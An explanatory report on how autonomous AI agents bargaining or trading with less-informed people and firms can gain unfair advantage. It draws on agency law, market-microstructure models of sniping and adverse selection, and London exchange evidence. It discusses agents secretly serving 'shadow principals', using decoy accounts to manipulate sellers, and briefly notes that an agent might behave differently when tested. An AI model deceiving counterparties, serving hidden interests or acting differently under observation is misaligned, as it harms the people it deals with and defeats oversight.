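# Governing autonomous AI agents that deal with less-informed people and firms

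## Agents, their principals and the people they deal with

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. People and firms use such agents to trade, set prices, bargain and shop. The agents often deal with a person who is slower, knows less, or does not know that a program is writing the messages. Governing these dealings means deciding what an agent may do to that person and who is responsible for it.

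Suppose a woman lists a used bicycle online for $200. She is moving house and would take $150 if she had to. Within a minute she gets an offer of $140, which she turns down, and after four more messages she settles at $165. The buyer's messages came from an AI agent working for a bicycle dealer, who had told it to buy road bikes in good condition as cheaply as possible and to pay up to $250 for this model.

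The dealer is the agent's *principal*, the person or firm for whom it acts. The word comes from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. The woman is the *counterparty*, the person, firm or agent on the other side of a dealing, to whom the agent normally owes no loyalty. She is also an *ordinary participant*, a person or small firm using a market without specialised speed, data or software. A rival dealer selling the same bicycle through an agent would also be a counterparty, but hardly an ordinary participant.

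Both sides gained from the sale. She would have accepted as little as $150 and the dealer would have paid up to $250, so there was $100 of possible gain to divide. At $165, she gained $15 and the dealer gained $85. The part that one side captures is its *surplus share*. Skilful bargaining moved the price within that range without changing the bicycle.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind such a buyer as a language model run in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result and starts again. For the buyer, this means estimating a price, sending an offer, reading the refusal and revising the offer. The paper reserves the term "agent" for systems with this loop. A broader definition also includes older trading and ticket bots, many of which follow fixed rules. Those bots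 provide by far the longest record of what happens when software deals with people.

Agents still do very little of the world's shopping. They made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) cites a figure of $20 million for orders placed by agents through the payment processor Stripe, which had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days a year earlier. But agents' use is growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agent orders across the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. In securities markets, by contrast, programs have traded for decades.

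### Failing a principal and exploiting a counterparty

The dealer's agent might have bought a child's bicycle by mistake, or paid $240 when $165 would have been enough. The dealer bears the cost of such failures, which are common. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

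It is harder to notice that an AI agent also serves someone else than to notice that it is incompetent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, start from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which whoever acts for you has their own aims and you can monitor them only imperfectly. Most users do not build the agents they rely on, and a developer, a platform or an advertiser may have shaped an agent's choices in ways the user cannot detect. Stocker and Lehr call these hidden beneficiaries "shadow principals". Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describe a shopper whose agent returns a short list with a sentence of explanation. The shopper does not see the products the agent dropped and cannot tell whether a seller paid for the ranking.

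The bicycle sale involved no such failure. The agent did what the dealer asked, did it well, and left the woman with $15 out of $100. Any objection would be to how the agent treated her, which a check on its obedience to the dealer would not detect. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

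The distinction matters because commercial pressure gradually improves agents for the people who deploy them but does nothing for counterparties. A dealer will notice if its agent overpays, complain and switch to a better one, but it has no reason to complain if the agent pushes sellers into accepting too little. This pressure may even make counterparties worse off, because an agent that serves its principal more faithfully also bargains more effectively against them.

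Some cases fall under both headings. An agent that lies to the woman when the dealer would have forbidden it wrongs her and exposes the dealer to a lawsuit. Shadow principals can also make the distinction less clear. If a marketplace supplies the buying agent and tunes it to favour sellers who pay commission, the user believes she is the principal, but in that respect the agent treats her as a counterparty, and a duty owed only to counterparties would not protect her. Governance here is mainly concerned, though, with the simpler case in which an agent serves its principal well but harms someone else.

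### Four sources of advantage

*Speed* is the simplest source. Suppose a cycling magazine declares the woman's model a collector's item at noon. An agent that monitors the magazine buys hers at the listed price of $200 by 12:01, but she doesn't read the article until that evening. The agent needed no private knowledge, because anyone could read the article. *Latency* is the delay between an event and a participant's response to it, and *latency arbitrage* is profit from trading at an out-of-date price before its owner can change it.

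An *information asymmetry* exists when one side knows relevant facts that the other does not. More time would not help the woman if she had no access to the dealer's records of past sales. Candelon and colleagues describe a real test from December 2025, in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Washington supermarket a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Each shopper saw one price, and only the seller's side could see all four. Instacart said that it had randomised the prices and used no personal data, and it ended its price tests within two weeks of the report. If that account is right, the company was not working out who would pay more, but the shopper who paid 20% above the lowest price still had no way to know it.

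*Skill in bargaining or prediction* can give one party an advantage even when both have the same facts. The woman wrote in her listing, which anyone could read, that the bicycle "must go by Saturday". An agent with experience of thousands of earlier negotiations could estimate from that, and from how quickly she replied to the first offer, that she would come down to about $165. She could not estimate the dealer's limit in the same way. The economist Markus Brunnermeier calls it *asymmetric understanding* when one side can predict the other's responses but not the other way around. Experiments such as Project Deal, in which agents traded for real people with real money, are meant to measure how much a better bargainer is worth.

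The last source is a *layered structure*, an arrangement of sub-agents, accounts or companies between the party that benefits and the act itself. Suppose the dealer's agent runs five buyer accounts. Four offer $120, so the fifth's offer of $165 looks generous. The woman thinks she has heard from five separate buyers, but all the offers came from one dealer. A layered structure can also help the dealer after the sale by leaving her nobody to complain to. A *delegation chain* forms when one agent passes a task and its authority to another, which may pass them on again. Each agent in the chain can then blame the next. Candelon and colleagues call the effect of such chains on responsibility inside companies "functional innocence", meaning that each decision is defensible on its own and everyone involved can say in good faith that they decided nothing.

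Each of these advantages is more useful in combination with the others. The dealer can use sales records to estimate what the bicycle will sell for, and prediction to estimate the lowest price its owner will accept. Speed lets the dealer close the deal before a neighbour offers $190, and the extra accounts keep the owner from suspecting that the low offers come from the same source. A fast agent that doesn't know what bicycles are worth will mostly buy bad ones.

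Scale matters as well, because an advantage too small to pursue in one bicycle sale becomes profitable over a hundred thousand. A human dealer spends an evening haggling an extra $35 out of a stranger. But software is cheap to copy, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so a developer can spread the high cost of training a system over millions of running instances.

Stocker and Lehr also expect agents to change how prices are set, which may matter more. In a market with posted prices, careful shoppers protect careless ones, because a shop that overcharges loses the careful shoppers' custom and has to lower the price for everybody. Agents make it cheap to negotiate every sale separately, in what Stocker and Lehr call a "market of one", and the price then depends on the two parties' bargaining power. They ask whether those with more computing power, data and skilled staff will have better bots,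 but say that nobody can yet forecast the outcome reliably.

Ordinary participants may well gain from having their own agents. Stocker and Lehr note that a buying agent could compare offers across platforms and switch between them more easily than a person would. Large firms can also be the less-informed party. By Forter's count, 80% of agent orders in the last week of November 2026 went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent adds goods to the cart and fills in the forms as a human shopper would. The need for protection therefore depends less on a party's size than on which side has the advantage in speed, information, skill or concealment in a given dealing.

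### When an advantage becomes unfair

Having an advantage is not wrong in itself. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned shortly before the public that the war between Britain and the United States was over. He bought a large quantity of tobacco without telling the seller, and the price then jumped. The US Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share the news, but it ordered a new trial because a jury should have considered whether he had deceived the seller when the seller asked if there was any news.

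The first half of that ruling has a sound economic basis. Research and skill cost money to acquire, and people acquire them because they can profit from them. If the dealer had to tell every seller what their bicycle would fetch, he would stop studying bicycles, and a rare frame would go to a scrapyard instead of a collector. A rule against deals in which one side knows more than the other would also end most trade.

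Law and economics therefore look for something beyond the advantage. The most familiar test is *deception*, which means creating a false belief. The dealer's agent may keep quiet about the $250 limit, but it may not invent a second bicycle "just like yours for $150". Identity is more contested. Candelon and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which Amazon argued that the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company, had entered its store disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the agent, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". That reasoning identifies who is acting but leaves open whether a counterparty is entitled to know that it is dealing with software. The case continues.

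*Manipulation* covers conduct that distorts the other side's judgment, or the signals it relies on, sometimes without a single false statement. For example, even if the dealer would have paid every $120 offer, the four decoy accounts would still have given the woman a false picture of demand. The line between manipulation and hard bargaining is blurry. An agent that waits until Friday night to reply because she needs the bicycle gone by Saturday is exploiting pressure it did not create, and most people would call that haggling.

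Another case is the *known mistake*. Suppose the woman means to list the bicycle at $200 but leaves off a zero, and an agent scanning for mispriced goods buys it for $20 within seconds. Courts in England and the United States will often refuse to hold a person to such a slip if the other side knew of it or plainly should have. They are much less ready to help someone who meant to ask $200 because she did not know the bicycle was worth $900. This distinction is workable for human buyers but awkward for agents, since someone has to decide what it means for a program, or for a dealer who was asleep at the time, to have "known" about the missing zero.

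A fourth test is whether a practice causes *harm the other side could not reasonably avoid*, regardless of what anyone knew. Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The eggs are a hard case under this test. Eighty cents is a small loss for one shopper, but regulators can add up small losses across many people. The shopper could have gone to another shop, but she had no reason to, because nothing on her screen suggested that her neighbour was paying less. Judging whether the benefits of price experiments outweigh the loss requires evidence that is mostly in the seller's hands.

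On the facts first given, the $165 sale passes all four tests. The agent did not lie or set up decoys, the price was not a mistake, and the woman could have refused and waited for another buyer. Someone may still dislike the 85-to-15 split, but that is an objection to how markets divide gains, and it would apply equally to a skilled human haggler.

Conduct can fail the *wasteful race* test, which comes from economics, without wronging any particular counterparty. Suppose ten dealers each pay for faster agents to reach new listings a second before the other nine. One of them gets the bicycle, as one would have anyway. The woman still receives $165 and the eventual rider gets the same bicycle, so the ten dealers' spending on speed has affected only who reaches the listing first. Stocker and Lehr worry about the same thing in negotiation, where they foresee "deadweight investments in bargaining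 position", spending that shifts the division of a gain without adding to it. Contract law offers little remedy, since no party has deceived or injured another in any way a court would recognise. The remedy, if there is one, lies in market design, for instance in rules that remove the advantage of being a second faster.

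## What economic theory says about faster and better-informed traders

A trader can lose a deal by knowing more than the other side. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper about the market for "lemons", an American word for cars that turn out to be bad. The same argument applies to used bicycles. Suppose each bicycle is worth between $0 and $1,000 to its owner, with every value in that range equally common, and 50% more to a buyer. Owners know how good their bicycles are but buyers cannot tell, so all the bicycles sell at one price.

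Every bicycle should be sold, because it is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at $600, only owners who value their bicycles below $600 will sell. The average bicycle on offer is then worth $300 to its owner and $450 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $600. At $450, the owners of the best remaining bicycles withdraw them, and the average one left is worth about $340 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price until no bicycles are left on the market. Owners of good bicycles lose too, because they cannot prove that their bicycles are good.

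Whether the market collapses depends on how much more buyers value the bicycles than their owners do. If buyers valued them at more than twice as much, all of them would sell. A market can therefore work despite a good deal of ignorance when the gain from trading is large, but even a little ignorance can stop trade when the gain is small.

### How an informed trader's profit becomes everyone's cost

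Stock traders often buy from or sell to a dealer, which quotes a lower price at which it will buy and a higher price at which it will sell. The gap between these prices is the *spread*. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises the standard explanation for it, which Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985. The dealer knows that some customers are better informed than it is and sets the spread to recover what it loses to them. That loss, from trading mostly when the other side knows more, is called *adverse selection*.

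Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. One customer in five knows which. The other four trade for reasons of their own, such as paying for a house, and are as likely to buy as to sell. A dealer that bought and sold at $100 would break even on average with the uninformed customers and lose $10 to each informed one. To avoid losing money overall, it has to sell at $102 and buy at $98. Out of a hundred customers, the 80 uninformed ones then lose an average of $2 each, or $160 in total, and the 20 informed ones gain $8 each, which is also $160. The dealer breaks even, so the informed traders' entire profit comes from the uninformed customers, even though both groups trade only with the dealer.

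If two customers in five are informed, the spread doubles from $4 to $8. An ordinary participant would see only that trading had become more expensive, and nobody would have deceived her.

All customers bear the cost because the dealer cannot tell which of them are informed. If it could, it would quote the informed ones a worse price and serve the rest at $100. Informed traders therefore have a reason to hide. Aldridge describes another 1985 model, by Albert Kyle, in which an informed trader hides by mixing its orders with those of uninformed traders. An AI agent that split its orders among many accounts would be hiding in much the same way.

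Informed trading imposes a cost, but it also tends to make prices more accurate. When a customer buys at $102, the dealer has reason to raise its estimate of the share's value from $100 to $102, so later customers trade at a price that is, on average, closer to the true value. This benefit is a weaker justification for profits that come from speed alone.

### Why faster machines do not remove the cost of speed

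Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that speed can cost investors money even when nobody has private information. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, explains that they chose assumptions favourable to investors. In their model, everyone sees the same public signal at the same moment, and it reveals exactly what a share is worth. The signal might be the price of a Chicago futures contract that tracks the same companies as a New York fund.

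Investors arrive at an average rate of *a* per minute, and each wants to buy or sell one share. There are also *N* trading firms with equally fast machines. One of them offers to sell at *s*/2 above the current value and to buy at *s*/2 below it, so the spread is *s*. The value jumps up or down by *J* an average of *b* times per minute.

Even though no one has private information, competition between the firms does not push the spread to zero, because exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival. When the value jumps by more than *s*/2, the other firms can profit by trading against the old quote, a form of latency arbitrage that traders call "sniping". They race to do this while the quoting firm races to cancel. Since all the machines are equally fast, the quoting firm wins only one time in *N*.

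A snipe earns the size of the jump minus half the spread. Averaged over time, the snipers' total prize per minute is

*L* = *b* · Pr(*J* > *s*/2) · E[*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2].

Here Pr is the chance that a jump is big enough to be worth sniping, and E is the average gain when it is. The quoting firm collects *a*·*s*/2 per minute from investors and loses *L* · (*N* − 1)/*N* to snipers. Each of the other firms makes *L*/*N*. Any firm can switch between quoting and sniping, so the two must pay equally well:

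*a*·*s*/2 − *L* · (*N* − 1)/*N* = *L*/*N*.

Moving the loss to the right-hand side makes *N* disappear and leaves the break-even condition:

*a*·*s*/2 = *b* · Pr(*J* > *s*/2) · E[*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2].

Suppose ten investors arrive per minute (*a* = 10), the value jumps once per minute (*b* = 1), and every jump is $1 (*J* = 1). As long as half the spread is below $1, every jump is worth sniping, so Pr is 1 and the condition becomes 10 · *s*/2 = 1 − *s*/2. Half the spread is therefore 1/11 of a dollar, or about 9 cents. An investor who buys a share and later sells it pays about 18 cents in total. Together, the ten investors pay about 91 cents per minute, which equals the prize for sniping one old quote.

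In a quieter market with one investor per minute, half the spread would be 50 cents, because fewer people share the same cost. On these assumptions, investors in thinly traded shares pay the most per trade.

The condition doesn't depend on how fast the machines are. If every firm bought a computer a thousand times faster, the quoting firm would still win one race in *N* and the spread would still be 18 cents. But a firm that was the only one not to upgrade would lose every race, so each has a reason to upgrade. Aldridge compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Budish gives the example of a cable between New York and Chicago on which Spread Networks spent $300 million in 2010. It cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, and faster links soon made it obsolete.

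Cheaper machines do not help investors either. In the version of the model where firms can pay to join the race, they keep joining until the prize only just covers their combined costs. At that point *a*·*s*/2 = *N*·*c*, where each of the *N* firms spends *c* per minute on speed. If *c* is 1/11 of a dollar, ten firms compete for the 91 cents. If *c* halves, twenty do. Investors pay the same as before, and the money goes on cables, chips and engineers. The running costs of AI agents keep falling, so where the reward is for being first, cheaper agents should attract more competitors without making trading any cheaper.

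Budish does not object to profits from private information, but argues that public information should get into prices for free. Sniping does almost nothing useful for anyone but the sniper, because the price would have adjusted a moment later anyway. The model's benchmark is an ideal market with a spread of zero, so it does not show that investors were better off with human dealers, who may have charged wider spreads for other reasons. Real spreads also reflect the older kind of adverse selection, and separating its effect from that of sniping takes detailed exchange records. As a remedy, Budish, Cramton and Shim propose batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at one price.

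### Traders that other traders cannot read

The theory of the third advantage, skill in prediction, is much less settled. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026), a paper for the central bankers' August meeting at Jackson Hole, begins by defining understanding relative to a particular question. A person understands something if learning more about how it works would not change the answer to that question. Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which doctors began prescribing in 1899 and scientists explained only in 1971. The explanation did not change the prescriptions, so by this definition society already understood aspirin for the question of when to take it.

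Understanding is *asymmetric* when one party understands, in this sense, how a second will respond to the situations that matter, but the second party's best picture of the first fails the same test and so systematically misleads it. In the previous section's example of the woman selling her bicycle, an agent may correctly predict that she will lower her price if it stays silent until Friday. She takes the silence to mean that the buyer has lost interest. She does not understand the agent, because knowing how it worked would change her mind about what the silence meant.

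Information asymmetry is a milder problem than asymmetric understanding. If one bond trader has seen better data than another, they may disagree about whether interest rates will rise next, but both know what a rise is. The better-informed trader could tell the other what she knows, and contracts and audits can deal with much of what she keeps to herself. Under asymmetric understanding, the agent's decision rule is hidden. An AI agent learns this rule in training as a vast set of numbers that researchers can only partly translate into human terms, so the person dealing with the agent would not understand the rule even if she were given the numbers. Asking the agent to explain itself may help, but as Brunnermeier points out, the explanation is another output of the same system and somebody has to check it.

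He also distinguishes asymmetric understanding from deeper reasoning about a shared model. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33. A player who expects everyone to reason that way picks 22. The second player has reasoned one step further than the first, but both know the rules and the kind of reasoning involved, and the first would understand the extra step as soon as the second explained it.

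Brunnermeier accepts that the player who picks 22 meets both halves of the formal definition, since she predicts the other player correctly and he misreads her. AI differs because it meets a further condition, that no adequate translation of the agent's rule is available to the other side. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on how well people can explain AI systems, and their ability to do so may improve.

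His main example, which has the same feature, is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be strong and helped AlphaGo win. Both players knew the rules and could see the whole board, so AlphaGo had no information that Lee lacked. Experts had no way of thinking about the position that made sense of the move. Once they worked out its logic, the asymmetry in understanding was gone.

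Go experts had a public record of every move and a strong motive to study it. Someone who sells one bicycle every ten years has neither, and the sale would be over before anyone could explain the agent's tactics to her. But being hard to read does not by itself give an agent an advantage. A program that trades erratically is hard to read but understands nothing, and two AI traders that cannot read each other are equally uninformed about each other.

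Brunnermeier expects asymmetric understanding to make prices less informative. When the price of wheat jumps, a baker can guess that somebody has heard bad news about the harvest, because she knows roughly how people trade on such news. If most of the trading comes from agents whose trading rules people cannot understand, she can no longer infer the news from the price, even though the price may still reflect it.

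He also expects people to leave the market. Prices normally make a lemons problem less severe by revealing some of what the informed side knows. Without that information, participation should fall faster and markets should break down sooner. Traders with poorer software might quit altogether or move to venues that exclude AI traders. Those who stayed would be reluctant to buy when prices fell for reasons they could not explain, which would make the fall worse.

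### How far the argument holds

Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He calls his policy discussion speculative and leaves the formal theory, and any measure of the gap in understanding, to future research. His predictions therefore rest on plausible reasoning, without an equation like the break-even condition for the spread. We cannot use them to calculate how opaque agents would have to become before a market failed, or how many people would leave first.

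The argument about prices also applies less directly to ordinary participants than to professionals. Someone who puts money into an index fund every month needs prices to be roughly right, but she does not study them for news. A price can be right even if nobody can explain it, so unexplained prices would mainly hurt central banks and traders who learn from the market. The fund investor might still pay indirectly, because a dealer that no longer understands its customers has good reason to widen its spread.

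The economist Raghuram Rajan, responding at the same meeting in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether the contest is really between humans and AI, or between humans with AI on both sides. If everyone has an agent, what matters is the difference between the agents. Brunnermeier allows for people who trade with AI help, but his predictions are gloomiest for those who trade without it.

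Rajan also doubts that humans are any easier to read or to align. A bank cannot know what a trader is thinking, but finance copes with this through measures such as demanding collateral, making traders share in losses, and limiting how much anyone can borrow. This is a good answer for banks, since collateral covers a default whatever caused it, but it does little for someone who has agreed to a bad price. The bicycle dealer pays in full and on time, and the woman still gets only $15 of the $100 gain.

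Rajan's last doubt is whether AI traders will all behave alike. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. He argues that such variety makes it harder for agents to coordinate. But this is weak evidence about trading, because models that word a verse differently could still sell on the same bad news. Rajan himself suggests that correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger, and cites the portfolio insurance of 1987, which had many investors selling automatically as prices fell. He also wonders whether AI might stay calm and keep buying when humans panic.

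### When ordinary participants have agents of their own

Part of a seller's advantage over a shopper comes from the trouble of looking elsewhere. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 how much even a little trouble can matter. Suppose every shop in town sells the same kettle for $20, and a shopper values the time it takes to visit another shop at $1. Any shop can then charge $20.90 without losing the customers already inside. The others can do the same, and the price gradually rises to what a monopolist would charge.

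An agent that checks every shop for a fraction of a cent removes the problem of costly search. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that agents may search more cheaply than people and know more about what is on offer, which should intensify competition between sellers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to also reduce gaps in knowledge and experience. For example, a family buys a house perhaps once a decade and deals with professionals who do it every day. An agent that draws on millions of past sales could give the family "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor".

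Their examples include used cars, so their argument is also a reply to Akerlof. A buyer's agent that cross-checked repair records, theft registers and past prices could tell many good bicycles from bad ones. Good bicycles would then sell for more, and their owners would return to the market. But the agent can only find what somebody has recorded, so the lemons problem remains when only the owner knows about a crack in the frame.

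An agent also needs information about what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf. When enough different qualities matter, even small errors in the clones leave people worse off than if they had met two candidates in person. Shahidi and colleagues note that a home seller cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things. Agents should therefore do better at tasks that involve few preferences, such as selling a bicycle by Saturday, than at tasks that involve many, such as choosing a home.

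Bargaining through AI agents can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. People often do better in a negotiation if they send someone less eager for a deal than they are, and Hadfield and Koh note that people can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human's. If the woman's agent refuses to accept less than $200 and the dealer's refuses to pay more than $150, there is no sale, and neither side gets any of the $100 gain it could have produced.

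Prices may also respond in ways that hurt shoppers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of lower search costs and more informative search separately. In one version of the model, all the sellers still attracting customers are of the same type. Lower search costs then never leave consumers worse off on average, even after sellers adjust their prices, but more informative search sometimes does. For example, a couple choosing a caterer might check the menu and date themselves and find six caterers that seem suitable and compete on price. An agent might also ask about a guest's allergy and rule out four of them. The couple avoid an unpleasant surprise at the wedding, but the two remaining caterers have less competition and can charge more. In some cases, the higher price outweighs the benefit of the better match.

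Even an agent that knows its user's preferences perfectly can push prices up. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model a platform that lists two of three products of different quality. Without AI, shoppers choose between the listed pair and give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. An AI agent considers all three products and picks the one that suits each shopper best. If the platform lists the two higher-quality products, shoppers on their own give too little weight to the difference in quality, which holds prices down. The agent gives quality its full weight, so both listed products can become more expensive if the third is a poor enough substitute.

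Guo and colleagues also study an AI assistant that shows each shopper her two best options and lets her choose. Suppose a shopper used to pay $900 for a good laptop because the only alternative on the site was a poor one at $300. The assistant now shows her the good laptop at $850 and a middling one at $600. Because these two are closer rivals, she notices the difference in price more than the difference in quality, and she buys the middling one. She spends $300 less than before but may give up more than $300 worth of quality, even though the assistant ranked both laptops correctly and the good one became cheaper. Consumers as a whole can still gain in such a market even if she loses.

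These models all assume that the agent is loyal. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the work of Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild doubts that agents will be loyal by default. A shop's own chatbot may be helpful, but its incentives are the shop's. Rothschild expects consumers to end up with agents they control, which will deal directly with businesses' agents. He warns that large platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate on their systems, which would keep customers locked in and let the platforms take a disproportionate share of the gains.

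### The assumptions that decide between the two cases

Better agents for ordinary people can reduce sellers' information advantage but cannot solve the problem created by races to trade first. A shopper who knows what kettles cost elsewhere gains when her neighbour learns it too, because shops then have to compete for them both. But only one trader can be first to an out-of-date price. If every investor in the Budish, Cramton and Shim model had a fast agent, somebody would still lose each race and the spread would be no smaller.

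Bargaining and prediction fall in between. An agent can tell the woman that similar bicycles sell for $190, which helps her no matter how good the dealer's agent is. How she and the dealer split the remaining gain may still depend on whose agent is better. Rajan's picture, in which humans on both sides have AI, is reassuring only if their agents are of similar quality, and people who seldom trade have less reason to pay for a good agent.

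The optimistic case also requires that enough competing sellers remain after agents rule out the unsuitable ones, and that agents are loyal in ways their users can check. Brunnermeier's argument applies to the consumer's own agent as much as to the dealer's. A woman who cannot tell why the dealer's agent went silent may be equally unable to tell why her own agent advised her to accept $165. She could judge her agent by its results, as people do with aspirin, if somebody published reliable records of the prices it got for other sellers. Unlike aspirin, however, an agent might behave differently when someone is testing it.

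## Evidence from automated trading in securities markets

The model by Budish, Cramton and Shim predicts that fast traders race each other to trade at out-of-date prices, but for years nobody could count the races. The records that exchanges publish contain only messages that change the *order book*, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. If five firms try to buy the same underpriced shares and one gets them, the public record contains that trade but not the four failed attempts, so the race looks the same as one investor buying shares.

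Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used *message data*, which contain every request that traders sent to the exchange and every reply, including the error messages sent to traders whose requests arrived too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the data from the London Stock Exchange. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

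To count as a race, a set of messages must come from at least two participants acting on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one must try to trade against a standing offer, while the others may try to do the same or to cancel the offer. At least one attempt must succeed and at least one must fail. The participants must also act at the same time, which is the hardest condition to define because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant.

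The solution was to check whether the second message could have been a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 microseconds to react to the result. If a second message arrived 100 microseconds after the first, its sender could not have known the first message's result. Both senders were probably reacting to something else, such as a price change in another market.

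The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence cannot explain that many, because if messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have come within 500 microseconds of each other only three or four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds in an eight-and-a-half-hour day, yet 22% of the trading by value took place in them.

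In the basic version of the model, the firm that posted the old price wins its share of races, but in London, traders cancelling the old price won only about 10% of races, and traders taking it won the other 90%. Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the offers that traded in races but had posted only 42% of them, so on balance they profited at the expense of slower participants. The slower participants tried to cancel less than 8% of the time, probably because their offers were taken before they knew the price was out of date.

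### What the races cost

The average race was worth only about £2. Dividing the total value of all races by the value of all trading gives a cost of 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent), or 42p on a £10,000 purchase of shares. If we leave out trading inside races, the cost is 0.53 basis points, or 53p on the same purchase. The second measure suits an ordinary investor better, since she does not take part in races.

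The same investor pays £3.17 because of the spread. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce this cost by about 17%, or roughly 53p.

Whoever posted the old price loses first. This may be a slower dealer, or a large investor whose software is buying or selling gradually. Wider spreads then pass the cost on to everyone, in proportion to how much they trade. A household that sells £10,000 of shares once a year loses about the price of a postage stamp or less. A pension fund that trades £1 billion loses £53,400, which comes out of its members' savings. The paper says that households need not worry about latency arbitrage when they plan for retirement, and these numbers support that, although the gains are still a lot of money for the few firms that win.

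The widely quoted worldwide total of about $5 billion a year is much less certain than the number of races. It applies the London rate to the value of shares traded around the world in 2018, but other markets may have more or fewer races. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. The estimate is $2.3 billion if "the same time" means within 50 microseconds, and $8.4 billion if it means within three milliseconds. The estimated saving for investors also depends on this window, and ranges from 7% to 42%.

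*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures trading at the Chicago exchange group CME and finds orders arriving within microseconds of each other. Races between traders are the leading explanation, but the study cannot confirm this because CME's public feed omits failed attempts. The best direct measurement of such races is therefore still eleven years old.

Traders can also profit on most trades but earn little overall. Dark pools are private venues that do not display orders and often copy their prices from a public exchange. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that when those copied prices are stale, high-frequency traders are on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades. But Aquilina and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that the potential profit from stale prices in UK dark pools was only £4.2 million a year.

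### Why automation also made trading cheaper

Trading costs fell substantially as computers replaced people on exchange floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Some of the best evidence comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically, first for some shares and then for others over several months. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld compared shares before and after the change and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, as Aldridge notes in her survey.

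This is compatible with the London findings because fast software does two jobs. Some of it posts prices at which others can trade, more cheaply than a human dealer would, and corrects those prices sooner. Other software trades against posted prices that are out of date, which is called sniping. Suppose automation cut the cost of a £10,000 trade from £8 to £3, and 50p of that £3 covered losses to sniping. Investors would save £5 per trade, and eliminating sniping could save them another 50p.

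Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, tried to measure fast trading that posts prices separately from fast trading that takes them. Public data do not identify high-frequency traders, so the researchers trained a model on 2009 data in which the Nasdaq exchange had labelled them. They then used it to estimate both kinds of activity in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in price-posting activity was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in price-taking activity was associated with 38% higher spreads. Fast firms may choose stocks partly because of their spreads, so the researchers put more weight on the opposite directions of the two results than on their exact size.

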